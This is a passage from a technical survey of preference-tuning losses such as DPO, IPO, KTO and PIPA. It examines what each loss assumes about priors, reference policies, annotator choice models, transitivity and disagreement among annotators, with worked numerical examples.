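The objection is therefore largely correct about average benchmark scores. A developer with a fixed budget will usually gain more from improving the preferred answers and tuning the settings than from switching to another pairwise loss.

The formulas may partly explain this. In the two-answer example, DPO and IPO both give A a probability above 99.9% at the values of $\beta$ and $\tau$ that scored best on Llama 3.1 8B, even when only 51% of annotators prefer it. SimPO does the same for answers of 200 tokens. Tuning for benchmarks has led to settings where these losses have almost the same target and the size of the majority barely affects it. A developer who picks $\beta$ from a leaderboard is therefore also choosing how the model treats disagreement among annotators, probably without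 meaning to.

Published recipes also use larger values of $\beta$, such as 0.1 for Index SLM and 0.5 for LLM-jp-4, and the targets remain far apart at these values. With $\beta = 0.1$, a 51% majority raises the probability of A from 10% to 14% under DPO and to almost 100% under KTO. An average benchmark score cannot show how close a trained model comes to either figure. Testing this would require prompts on which the split among annotators is known, and a measurement of how often each trained model gives the majority's answer.

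## In what sense does a loss contain a prior?

In the two-answer example, 80% of annotators prefer A, but DPO with $\beta = 1$ gives A a probability of only 31% because the reference policy gave it 10%. Statisticians call a belief held before seeing the data a prior, and it can shift their conclusions in much the same way. Papers on preference tuning use "prior" to mean three different things.

In papers on preference tuning, "prior" often means a distribution over responses, such as the reference policy. Sometimes it means a distribution over possible scores or model parameters, which is closer to ordinary statistical usage. And sometimes it means any premise a derivation needs, such as that half of all answers are good. The distinction matters because the three kinds of prior behave differently as votes accumulate.

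### The reference policy as a prior over responses

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that tuning needs the KL penalty even when the scores capture people's preferences perfectly, since the policy would otherwise still collapse onto one answer. They point out that the formula for the best policy under the penalty has the form of Bayes' rule:

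$$\underbrace{\pi^*(y \mid x)}_{\text{posterior}} = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\underbrace{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}_{\text{prior}}\;\underbrace{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}_{\text{evidence}}$$

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by how well that possibility fits the evidence, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. In the South African example with $\beta = 1$, the evidence factors are 7.39 for "Ramaphosa", 2.72 for "I am not sure" and 1 for "Zuma", and the posterior is the best policy calculated earlier. We can think of the evidence as the fact that the answer is good, where higher-scoring answers are more likely to count as good. The tuned policy then describes what the reference model would say if we kept only its good answers.

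Korbak and colleagues give a simpler case, a dialogue system that must never curse. Multiplying the prior by zero for every text that contains a curse word and by one for every other text keeps the relative probabilities of the remaining texts the same. The system therefore stops cursing and otherwise talks as before.

On this reading, $\beta$ sets the strength of the evidence. Halving it squares every evidence factor, as if the same evidence had been received twice. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the update as modest when the penalty is strong. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) still uses this reading and proves the equivalence again for black-box agents. Korbak and colleagues find the reading useful in practice because it separates two ways a developer can fail, by choosing the wrong target distribution or by approximating the right one badly.

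In *Differential Information*, Won, Lee and colleagues (2025) separate the evidence from the prior. They suppose that learning some fact about an answer, such as that it is safe, turns the reference policy into the tuned one, and that this fact depends only on the answer, not on the model that wrote it. The distribution over answers given that fact alone, which they call the Differential Information Distribution, is the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ rescaled to sum to one. In the South African example, it gives "Ramaphosa" 67%, "I am not sure" 24% and "Zuma" 9%, the posterior for someone who initially thought the three answers equally likely.

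Won and colleagues use this distribution to explain why DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred responses. They argue that if the evidence is more spread out than the reference policy, training flattens the policy and takes probability away from the responses it used to favour. On UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, they estimated the entropy (a measure of spread) of the evidence at 620 with $\beta = 0.1$, against 375 for the reference policy, and the preferred responses did lose probability. Their argument connecting the difference in entropy to this drop is qualitative, and they note that one of their other entropy estimates may be an outlier caused by unstable measurement.

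### What more votes do to a prior

More data normally reduce a prior's influence. Suppose a statistician estimates the gap in score between A and B, starting from the belief that it is probably small, expressed as a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After each batch of votes, they put the most probable gap into the formula for the best policy, with $\beta = 1$ and a reference probability of 10% for A. Plain DPO, trained on the same votes until its loss is at its minimum, gives different results.

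| Votes | Estimated gap, with a prior on scores | Probability of A, with that prior | Probability of A, plain DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, for A | 0.40 | 14% | 100% |
| 10, of which 8 for A | 0.90 | 21% | 31% |
| 100, of which 80 for A | 1.31 | 29% | 31% |
| 10,000, of which 8,000 for A | 1.39 | 31% | 31% |

The prior on scores restrains the policy after a single vote and has almost no effect after 10,000. The reference policy doesn't provide that initial restraint, and its effect doesn't fade as votes accumulate. DPO's minimum depends on the share of votes for A, not their number, so ten votes and 10,000 votes with the same split both give A a probability of 31% here. A single vote for A gives it 100%, because that vote is unanimous.

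Votes inform only the evidence factor. More votes estimate that factor more precisely but do not make it larger, and the reference probability still multiplies it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that DPO "must overcome the reference odds" where the reference policy favours the losing answer. Only a lower $\beta$ or a different reference policy would change the result.

Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) confirmed this in a simulation in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*. They simulated an annotator whose ideal distribution over the numbers from −10 to 10 had two peaks, then used DPO to tune a model whose starting distribution had one broad peak. At $\beta$ values of 1, 4 and 16, the tuned model matched the theoretical target, which is the starting model's distribution multiplied by the annotator's distribution raised to the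 power $1/\beta$.

Plain DPO has no prior over scores, since it only makes the recorded votes as probable as possible. Some methods, such as *MaPPO* (2025), add an explicit prior to this maximum-likelihood step. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DPO itself as finding the most probable policy under a prior that favours policies close to the reference. But the loss the paper derives has a separate KL penalty that plain DPO lacks. That loss also averages over the votes, whereas a true posterior would add them up, so the penalty keeps the same relative weight however large the dataset grows.

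The Bayesian reading therefore accurately describes the target, but it doesn't make the reference policy a provisional belief that the data will eventually correct. It also offers limited guidance on choosing settings such as $\beta$, as Korbak and colleagues concede.

### PIPA: priors as constraints

*PIPA* (Prior-Informed Preference Alignment; Wang, Li and Liu, 2025) uses "prior" in the broadest sense. It treats preference tuning as an estimation problem. Each answer $y$ has a label $c$, which is 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one, and the aim is to estimate $p(y \mid x, c=1)$, the distribution of good answers. If we know nothing else, the best estimate comes from imitating the good answers, and the bad ones contribute nothing. Learning from bad answers requires an assumption that links the two groups. Wang and colleagues write this assumption as a constraint on the estimate, which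 they call prior information.

They recover DPO from two constraints:

$$p(y \mid x, c=0) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x), \qquad p(c=1 \mid x) = p(c=0 \mid x) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

In words, rejected responses follow the reference policy, and good and bad responses are equally common. Now take a pair with one good and one bad answer, and let the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ stand for the distribution of good answers. Bayes' rule gives the chance that $y_1$ is the good one:

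$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}{\pi_\theta(y_1)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)+\pi_\theta(y_2)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)} = \sigma\big(\rho_\theta(y_1)-\rho_\theta(y_2)\big)$$

The negative logarithm of this expression is the DPO loss with $\beta = 1$. The derivation uses no hidden score and no KL-regularised goal. In the two-answer example, A makes up 10% of the bad answers. For A to be the good answer in 80% of mixed pairs, it must make up 31% of the good answers. Under this derivation, DPO's 31% is the correct share for A rather than a compromise with the reference policy.

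The equivalence covers only some of the ways DPO is used in practice, because the DPO formula in the proof has no $\beta$. The theorem does not apply to the version Wang and colleagues trained for their own experiments, where they set $\beta$ to 0.1.

KTO keeps the constraint on bad answers but replaces the equal split:

$$\log\frac{p(c=0 \mid x)}{p(c=1 \mid x)} = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

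By Bayes' rule, the probability that an answer is good becomes $\sigma(\rho_\theta(y)-z_0)$, which is KTO's curve with $\beta = 1$. The constraint is strange because it makes the ratio of bad to good answers depend on the divergence, even when no labels change. At the start of training, the divergence is zero and the two classes are equally common. If the policy moved to always answering "Ramaphosa", the divergence would be 1.20 and the constraint would imply 3.3 bad answers for every good one. Wang and colleagues remark that this assumption does not seem natural.

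KTO also maximises the average probability of the recorded label, whereas DPO maximises the average log probability. This helps explain why KTO pushed the majority's answer to almost 100% in the earlier example. Suppose 60% of the labels on an answer are "good" and the model predicts "good" with probability $q$. The average probability of the recorded label is $0.6q + 0.4(1-q)$, which is highest at $q = 1$. The average log probability is highest at $q = 0.6$.

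Wang and colleagues built two losses. PIPA-N keeps DPO's constraint on bad answers but learns the class ratio with a small added network. PIPA-M requires good and bad answers together to follow the reference policy. On paired mathematics data with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, PIPA-N scored 80.3 on GSM8K, against 76.7 for KTO and 68.4 for DPO. They tuned the learning rates but not $\beta$, so these figures are weak evidence of how good DPO can be.

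Wang and colleagues' further tests come close to auditing a premise. The reference model had trained for three epochs on correct solutions, so it was an odd choice to represent the distribution of wrong ones. To make the premise more accurate, they trained another model on wrong solutions only and used it as PIPA-N's prior. The GSM8K score barely changed, from 79.98 to 79.83, and the MATH score fell from 52.78 to 50.84. They suspect that a few epochs of training were too few to produce an accurate prior. The loss may also work for some reason other than its premise being true, and the experiment doesn't rule out either explanation.

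Relaxing the equal split between classes seemed to help. Fixing the added network's output at one half lowered the GSM8K score from 78.2 to 73.5 and the MATH score from 51.8 to 47.9. But the network also evaluates partly written answers, so the class ratio may not account for the whole drop.

### Translating losses into logic

Another way to make a loss explicit is to translate it into statements that are true or false. *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (Richardson, Srikumar and Sabharwal, 2024) starts from two statements, "the winner is a valid output of the model" and "the loser is a valid output of the model". Each is true with the probability that the model gives to that response. The rule behind many losses is that if the loser is valid, the winner must be valid too.

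The losses differ in which combinations of true and false they count. Suppose the model gives the winner a probability of 0.6 and the loser 0.2.

| Winner valid | Loser valid | Weight | ORPO's preference term counts it for | DPO without a reference counts it for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.12 | Neither | Both |
| Yes | No | 0.48 | Winner | Winner |
| No | Yes | 0.08 | Loser | Loser |
| No | No | 0.32 | Neither | Neither |

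ORPO compares 0.48 with 0.08, a ratio of 6, and DPO without a reference compares 0.60 with 0.20, a ratio of 3. The usual method assumes that a row satisfies a formula or its negation but never both, so Richardson and colleagues had to extend it to allow the "both" entry. They prove that a single formula cannot express every loss they studied if the translation proceeds piece by piece. They therefore add two lists to the formula, one of the rows that count at all and one of the rows that count for both sides.

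Full DPO adds the same two statements about the reference model. Four statements make a truth table with 16 rows, and each row can count for the winner, the loser, both or neither. That allows $4^{16}$, or about 4.3 billion, possible losses, of which researchers have tried very few.

The translation shows which relation among the model's outputs a loss encourages. It leaves out $\beta$, length normalisation and the shape of the penalty curve, so it gives DPO and IPO the same logic, even though the 80% vote leads DPO to 31% and IPO to 13%. It also contains no statement about annotators.

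### One loss fits many theories of choice

*DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a large class of losses, we cannot infer a theory of the annotator from the formula, so in that sense these losses do not contain one.

The loss has two parts. The first computes a difference in reward, $\Delta$, from the trained policy and the reference. The second is a strictly increasing function $\psi$ that turns $-\Delta$ into a penalty, which for DPO is $\log(1+e^{-\Delta})$. The analysis allows any model of human choice in which the probability of choosing $y_1$ over $y_2$ is $F\big(u(y_1)-u(y_2)\big)$, where $u$ is a utility and $F$ is strictly increasing. Bradley–Terry is the case where $F$ is the logistic function. People may also abstain, so the probabilities of the two choices may add up to less than one.

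The main theorem connects any such $\psi$ with any such $F$ through a strictly proper loss. A loss on stated probabilities is strictly proper if only the true probabilities minimise its average. The loss in the theorem uses the inverse of $F$ to turn a probability back into a difference in utility, then applies $\psi$. A different $F$ requires a different proper loss, but the formula that training minimises stays the same. Zhou and colleagues conclude that designers of such losses "can completely forget the human choice part".

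SimPO's margin is an example of how easily a theory can be fitted to a loss after the fact. Zhou and colleagues note that the margin had no formal justification, and their framework supplies one. Under that framework, a margin of 0.5 means that an annotator facing two equally good answers would pick each 38% of the time and abstain the other 24%. Nothing suggests that the annotators behind SimPO's training data behaved this way.

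Every model in the theorem's family still gives each response one shared utility, so the theorem doesn't cover a group whose majority preferences form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A). The theorem also requires the curve to be strictly increasing, which excludes IPO's squared loss because its penalty rises again once the gap is large enough.

Compatibility with a choice model also doesn't guarantee that a loss recovers the true scores. Suppose annotators follow a normal curve instead of a logistic one and A's true lead is 1. Then 84% choose A, and DPO's implicit reward gap settles at 1.67, so DPO gets the ranking right but overstates the gap. The proper loss for the normal curve matches DPO's penalty for votes in one direction but needs a different penalty for votes in the other, whereas DPO uses the same penalty for both. The choice model therefore still matters to a developer who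 wants to interpret the learned scores.

### Premises and targets

There are several derivations of DPO, and each gives DPO's 31% a different meaning. All rows below use the same votes and reference policy, with $\beta = 1$.

| Derivation | Premise | What A's 31% is |
|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | Votes follow score differences, and the goal penalises distance from the reference | The best trade-off between score and distance |
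| Dumoulin and colleagues, absolute votes | Annotators choose in proportion to their own ideal distribution, which gives A 80% | A blend of the annotators' ideal and the reference |
| Dumoulin and colleagues, relative votes | Annotators judge how far each answer improves on the reference | The annotators' ideal itself |
| Wang and colleagues | Rejected answers follow the reference | A's share of good answers |
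| Won and colleagues | Preferred answers follow the reference, and rejected ones follow a distribution that gives A 2.7% | The intended target policy |

The premises of the last two rows cannot both hold on useful data, because if preferred and rejected answers both followed the reference policy, the votes would split evenly and there would be nothing to learn. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* helps explain why both derivations still work. It proves that DPO's loss is minimized by the reference policy reweighted by the ratio of the preferred distribution to the rejected one, whether or not Bradley–Terry holds. Each premise sets one of those two distributions equal to the reference policy. Neither premise fits pairs like those used for Olmo 3's reasoning model, where a large model wrote every preferred answer and a small model wrote every rejected one, but the theorem still gives plain DPO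 a definite target on such pairs.

Votes alone cannot settle which of Dumoulin and colleagues' two readings is right, because both predict exactly the same votes. To investigate a similar question with real data, Won and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on two preference datasets, once with standard DPO and once with the reference policy removed from the implicit reward. Standard DPO earned higher scores from a separate reward model, and they infer that the votes record a desired change to the reference policy rather than the desired policy itself. The result shows which target scores higher under that reward model. It is weaker evidence about the annotators, because a blend of their ideal with a fluent reference model could score higher than the ideal alone even if they had judged the answers in absolute terms. Another problem with the relative reading is that developers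 reuse public datasets with many different reference models, and the same votes cannot express improvement over all of them.

A derivation supplies premises that are sufficient for the loss to reach the stated goal. If one of them fails, the loss still has a target, which may or may not suit the developer. Neither a false premise nor an elegant derivation therefore settles whether the loss is suitable. An audit would do better to examine the population target (the estimand, in econometrics) and the conditions under which it matches the developer's written goal.

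On the two-answer prompt, a developer who wants the majority's answer to be the more likely one needs $\beta$ below 0.63. A developer who wants the model's answers to mirror the votes, with A at 80%, needs a $\beta$ of 0.39. On another prompt with the same 80% vote but an evenly split reference policy, mirroring the votes requires a $\beta$ of 1. No single $\beta$ mirrors the votes on both prompts, and nothing we could learn about how annotators choose would change this.

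## What do the losses assume about how a person chooses?

A preference-tuning loss fits scores to people's votes between pairs of answers. Whether those scores measure quality depends on how people turn their impressions into votes. The simplest case is a single annotator, or a group that shares one view, judging the same pairs many times. Disagreement between people with different values adds further problems.

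*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry model by assuming that the difference in quality an annotator perceives between two answers follows a logistic distribution, with a mean equal to the true gap in score and a scale of one. The perceived difference varies from one occasion to the next, and the annotator votes for whichever answer looks better at the time.

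### What logistic choice predicts

In the South African example, "Ramaphosa" scored 2, "I am not sure" 1 and "Zuma" 0. The model predicts that the annotator picks "Ramaphosa" over "I am not sure" 73% of the time, and "I am not sure" over "Zuma" also 73% of the time. Both rates are odds of 2.72 to 1. Under the model, these odds multiply, so the odds of picking "Ramaphosa" over "Zuma" must be 7.39 to 1, or 88%.

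Suppose a person prefers answer A to B, and B to C, at least 50% of the time. Weaker theories of choice put fewer limits on how often that person prefers A to C. Weak stochastic transitivity, which Toyoda (2026) studies in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, requires only that this third rate also be at least 50%. Strong stochastic transitivity requires it to be at least as high as the larger of the other two. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) point out in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that anyone who chooses by comparing one score per answer, plus independent random noise, must satisfy the strong condition whatever the distribution of the noise.

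| "Ramaphosa" over "Zuma", if the other two rates are 73% | Weak transitivity | Strong transitivity | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| 80% | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| 60% | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| 40% | Fails | Fails | Fails |

A rate of 80% might mean only that the curve isn't logistic. At 60%, no single score with independent noise can explain the votes, whatever the curve.

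The shape of the curve is hard to test with ordinary votes. A normal curve that matches the two 73% rates predicts 89% for the third, while the logistic curve predicts 88%. Separating the two by two standard errors takes about 4,000 votes on that pair. The predictions differ more when votes are lopsided. If the first two rates are 95%, the logistic curve predicts that the worst answer beats the best once in 362 votes, and the normal curve predicts once in about 2,000.

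Bradley–Terry also implies that the chance of choosing one answer over another stays the same whatever other answers the annotator has seen. A third answer that nearly copies one of the two, or is obviously bad, could change that chance. To test this, developers would have to show people the same pair with and without the third answer.

The losses assume that an answer's position on the screen doesn't affect the choice. Suppose the better answer's true score is 1 point higher than the other's, but appearing first adds 0.5 to an answer's apparent score. If the better answer always comes first, it wins 82% of votes and DPO learns a gap of 1.5. Randomising the order brings the rate to 72%, close to the 73% expected without a position effect. Developers can measure this effect by comparing how often the first and second answers win, but the usual training record of prompt, winner and loser doesn't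 include the order.

Finally, the model assumes that a given gap in quality always produces the same error rate. A gap of 1 means the annotator picks the worse answer 27% of the time on every prompt. Within a single prompt this only sets the unit for the scores, but DPO applies the same $\beta$ to all prompts. If a tired annotator's impressions vary twice as much on some prompts, the annotator picks the better answer only 73% of the time when the true gap is 2, and DPO learns a gap of 1. The votes cannot show whether the answers were closer in quality or the annotator was less careful.

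### What IPO drops and what it keeps

IPO works without the logistic curve or a hidden score. Azar and colleagues score each answer by its Borda count, the average chance that an annotator prefers it to an alternative drawn from the distribution that supplied the compared answers. IPO's target favours answers with high Borda counts, subject to a KL penalty like DPO's.

Suppose an annotator prefers A to B 60% of the time, A to C 55% and B to C 90%. These rates violate strong transitivity, so no Bradley–Terry scores fit them exactly. If the three answers are equally common in the data, and a comparison between identical answers counts as one half, B's average win rate is 60% and A's is 55%. IPO therefore raises B more than A, although A beats both other answers. DPO would also rank B first if all three pairs were equally common, because a Bradley–Terry fit then orders answers by total wins.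 Unlike DPO's score, IPO's keeps its meaning as an average win rate when Bradley–Terry fails. If C were absent from the data, both losses would favour A.

IPO still assumes that each pair has a stable preference rate, so it treats votes from different days as draws from the same distribution. It also reduces each answer to one number, its average win rate. If the annotator prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time, all three averages are 50% and IPO leaves the reference policy unchanged.

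### KTO's model of a person

KTO borrows its account of human judgement from experiments in which Tversky and Kahneman asked people what certain sum they would accept in place of a gamble. From the answers they estimated how much people value an outcome $z$ relative to a reference point $z_0$. Ethayarajh and colleagues give the curve as

$$v(z) = \begin{cases}(z-z_0)^{\alpha} & \text{if } z \ge z_0\\[2pt] -\lambda\,(z_0-z)^{\alpha} & \text{if } z < z_0\end{cases}$$

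The median exponent $\alpha$ was 0.88 and the median $\lambda$ was 2.25. An exponent below one produces diminishing sensitivity, so doubling a gain multiplies its value by only 1.84. $\lambda$ measures loss aversion, so a loss of \$100 counts 2.25 times as much as a gain of \$100.

KTO keeps the reference point but changes the rest. Ethayarajh and colleagues replace the power curve with a logistic one because the exponent makes training numerically unstable. The logistic curve flattens much sooner: with $\beta = 1$, doubling a gain from 5 to 10 multiplies its value by 1.01, compared with 1.84 on the measured power curve. KTO's default settings also remove loss aversion by giving desirable and undesirable answers equal weight. After adjusting for the number of answers of each kind, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving desirable answers between 1 and 1.5 times the weight of undesirable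 ones, whereas loss aversion would give undesirable answers more weight. They suggest weighting undesirable answers more heavily for tasks such as preventing toxic output.

Giving undesirable answers twice the weight of desirable ones is close to the measured loss aversion. This setting lowered a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 52.6 to 30.5. Removing the reference point instead lowered the score to 49.0. These results help a developer choose settings, but a reasoning benchmark doesn't measure how people value text.

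There is very little evidence that the gambling results carry over to annotation. People in the original experiments could see the sums of money at stake, whereas KTO's $z$ is a log-ratio of model probabilities that no annotator sees. The gambles had uncertain outcomes, but an annotator reads the whole answer before judging it. KTO's reference point is an average over everything the policy might write, though Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that people would give extra weight to answers they had recently judged. They also concede that the money curve is "almost certainly different from how humans perceive the relative goodness of text" and leave finding the right curve to future work.

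Pairwise votes could not settle that question. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that, if the reference point stays fixed, adding the same amount to every score for a prompt changes the values but not the votes. With a reference point of 1 and $\beta = 1$, scores of 2, 1 and 0 have logistic values of 0.73, 0.50 and 0.27. Adding 10 to each score raises all three values above 0.99. Testing KTO's model would need another kind of data, such as judgements of single answers.

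### Repeated votes, cycles and calibration

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer in each pair was written with access to personal information about them, and the other without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time overall, 73.9% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better".

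Bradley–Terry allows for this kind of inconsistency because it treats each choice as random. If someone picks the better answer 80% of the time, two independent votes agree with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2$, or 68%. By the same calculation, the repeat votes imply a rate of about 85% for "much better" votes and about 71% for "slightly better" ones. A DPO record doesn't distinguish between the two. But the sample is too small for firm conclusions. Only 29 of the repeated pairs were "slightly better" ones, and there is about a 23% chance that coin flips would match the first votes on those pairs at least as often.

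Cycles challenge a single score more directly, but researchers make different assumptions about whether one person's preferences contain them. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) assumes that each person ranks the answers strictly, so cycles appear only when different people's votes are pooled. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, hold that cycles arise when different attributes decide different comparisons. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) hypothesises that preferences are mixed, transitive for general quality but cyclic for matters of style such as brevity.

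Counting cycles in single votes doesn't resolve this, because even an annotator who follows Bradley–Terry exactly, with the scores of the South African example, would produce a cycle in 13% of triples by chance. Coin flips would produce one in 25%. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of language models' choices between films, describes a better procedure. It compares the observed share of cycles with the shares expected from coin flips and from the fitted Bradley–Terry model, then checks how well the fitted scores predict pairs left out of the fit.

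Finding no significant cycles is also weak evidence of transitivity, because the data may be too sparse to reveal them. Toyoda's test instead starts from the hypothesis that weak transitivity fails. For every three answers, it measures how much worse the votes fit the closest intransitive pattern than they fit unrestricted rates. Preferences count as transitive only if the smallest of these differences is large enough. Mild preferences therefore require many votes. For three answers with an observed majority of 55% on each pair, the result becomes significant at the 5% level only after about 420 votes per pair. Toyoda has so far tried the method only on simulated votes.

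Calibration is easier to check. A developer can collect the held-out pairs on which the trained model predicts an 80% preference for one answer and see whether those answers won 80% of the votes. One vote per pair is enough, since the check averages over many pairs. The check can miss errors that cancel out, such as overconfidence on poems and underconfidence on code, so developers should repeat it for each kind of prompt.

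### Whether there is a preference to measure

These tests presuppose that the annotator has a preference, however noisy. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that this is often false. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish genuine preferences from three other sources of an answer. People may have no view and answer anyway (a non-attitude), construct a view on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, or misread the task.

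In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person had rated an identical prompt and answer at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 of these cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the researchers found that 16.7% of the paired ratings they examined for equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points. One annotator rated two descriptions of the same sabotage of a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0.

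The 57% figure doesn't show how common non-attitudes are in preference data generally, because all 44 cases were selected for being inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also separated non-attitudes from constructed preferences mainly by whether the content gave any basis for a view, so their finding that content predicts the category is partly circular. In addition, all of these are ratings of single items, and someone who uses a 100-point scale erratically might still choose consistently between two answers side by side. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons with a clear difference in quality reflect stable preferences.

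Inconsistency can also bias an average. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher than the other half, and removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts. Part of this may be a ceiling effect, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. It is still unknown whether removing such annotators improves a trained model.

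Ghafouri and colleagues object to using a richer noise model to account for all this, because a noise model treats a weak preference, a missing one and a reaction to wording as the same thing. They agree that if someone chooses A in 75% of contexts, training on that as a weak preference is defensible. Even purely random votes affect DPO. If 30% of the votes on "Ramaphosa" against "Zuma" were coin flips, the 88% majority would shrink to 77% and the learned gap from 2 to 1.2. Consistency checks also miss annotators who reliably apply different meanings of the instructions, for example when one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive.

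### When the annotator is a language model

Developers can ask a language model to make the same comparison hundreds of times, which makes the tests above practical. Chawla and colleagues did this with seven open-weight models, using 50 items for each of four tasks: picking the funnier joke, the person to sacrifice in a driving dilemma, the larger city and the longer-lived isotope. They presented every pair to each model in both orders and in four wordings. In nearly every case, violations of strong transitivity were larger than a single ordering with random noise could explain, and they remained significant when the researchers held wording and order fixed. For example, gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

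Chawla and colleagues propose that each model draws on several internally consistent orderings, and they report that a mixture of Bradley–Terry models often predicts held-out choices better than a single such model. This can't be the whole explanation, because in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture put essentially all its weight on one ordering.

*Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) reports a milder result for ten Llama models. It tested weak transitivity and a mixture of transitive preferences, and only one model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, violated both. The two results are compatible, since a mixture of consistent orderings can violate strong transitivity.

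Many recipes make cyclic preferences impossible. The judge for LLM-jp-4 rated each answer separately, and a ranking by rating is always transitive. But the higher-rated answer then always wins, which contradicts the logistic assumption that the worse answer sometimes wins. Olmo 3's rule that the larger model's answer is always better contradicts it too. In these cases, the recorded votes don't show how large the gap between the two answers is.

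A language model can judge consistently and still be wrong about what people prefer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language model given a user's personal information predicted that user's clear preferences only 59.6% of the time, and it chose the personalised answer much more often than users did. Asking the same model again would reproduce this bias, so repeatability is weaker evidence of validity for a language model than for a person. A harder test is to alter the answers without changing their meaning. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) found that language models judging long answers to questions were vulnerable to such changes when they were designed to mislead.

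### Learning without knowing the curve

If annotators don't follow the logistic curve, DPO can learn the wrong score gaps between responses and therefore the wrong policy. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) gives a method for learning the policy that doesn't require the developer to know the curve. It assumes only that the chance of an annotator voting for one response over another rises with the gap between their scores.

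The argument starts from a goal close to DPO's, which is to maximize the average score within a fixed KL budget $\kappa$. As in DPO's derivation, the best policy's log-ratios equal the true scores up to a common scale and a shift that cancels when two answers are compared. The scale can be folded into the unknown curve, so the chance of a vote depends on the pair only through the difference in log-ratios. Econometricians call this structure a single-index model.

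Kallus develops three ways to fit it. The first sorts the recorded pairs by their current difference in log-ratio, fits the best rising curve to the votes, adjusts the policy to make the votes more probable under that curve, and repeats. The second estimates the curve by averaging the votes on pairs with similar differences. The third skips the curve and trains the policy so that pairs in which the first answer won have larger differences than pairs in which it lost. None of the three determines the overall scale of the log-ratios, so the developer then rescales them until the policy uses up the KL budget.

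The budget partly replaces the logistic curve in determining how far the policy moves from the reference. In the earlier two-answer example, where the reference policy gave A 10%, a budget of 0.16 would give A 31% if that were the only prompt, whether 80% or 99% of votes favoured A. Without a known curve, the size of a majority is meaningful only relative to other majorities.

Kallus proves that the learned policy approaches the best one if the budget is tight enough to bind, the model can represent the best policy, the data cover the answers that the reference policy gives, and the votes rule out distorted versions of the scores. With three or more answers per prompt, the votes can meet this last condition because the gaps between scores must add up. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, A leads C by 2. Cubing the gaps would preserve their order but give 1, 1 and 8, which no set of scores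 can produce. A dataset with one pair per prompt can also meet the condition if the sampling process could have produced the other pairs.

The experiments are small and use simulated votes. In the first, the simulated annotator chooses the better answer 56% of the time at a gap of 1 and 94% at a gap of 2. DPO's average reward fell as the curve moved from the logistic shape towards this one, while the method that averages similar pairs did best throughout. Kallus then trained Qwen3-0.6B on 5,000 prompts, with votes generated from a reward model's scores. The methods performed similarly under a logistic curve, and DPO again did worse under the other curves, but Kallus advises reading the result qualitatively because there were only four runs per method. The two methods that estimate the curve were less stable in this experiment than in the first.

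The method still assumes one score per answer and one curve for all prompts and pairs. It could handle a constant share of random votes, which only flatten the curve, but not cycles or an annotator who judges code carefully and greetings at random. Kallus also considers a weaker assumption, under which the curve may differ from pair to pair as long as the better answer wins more than half the time. The votes then show which answer is better but not by how much, which is generally too little information to determine the best policy for a model as flexible as a neural network.

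## What do the losses do when annotators disagree?

Most preference datasets pool votes from many people and drop the annotators' identities. Even if each person follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the pooled votes usually don't. A single language model acting as judge can cause the same problem if it draws on several orderings, as Chawla and colleagues propose.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two equally large groups, here called P and Q, score three responses to the same prompt.

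| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group P | 6 | 1 | 4 |
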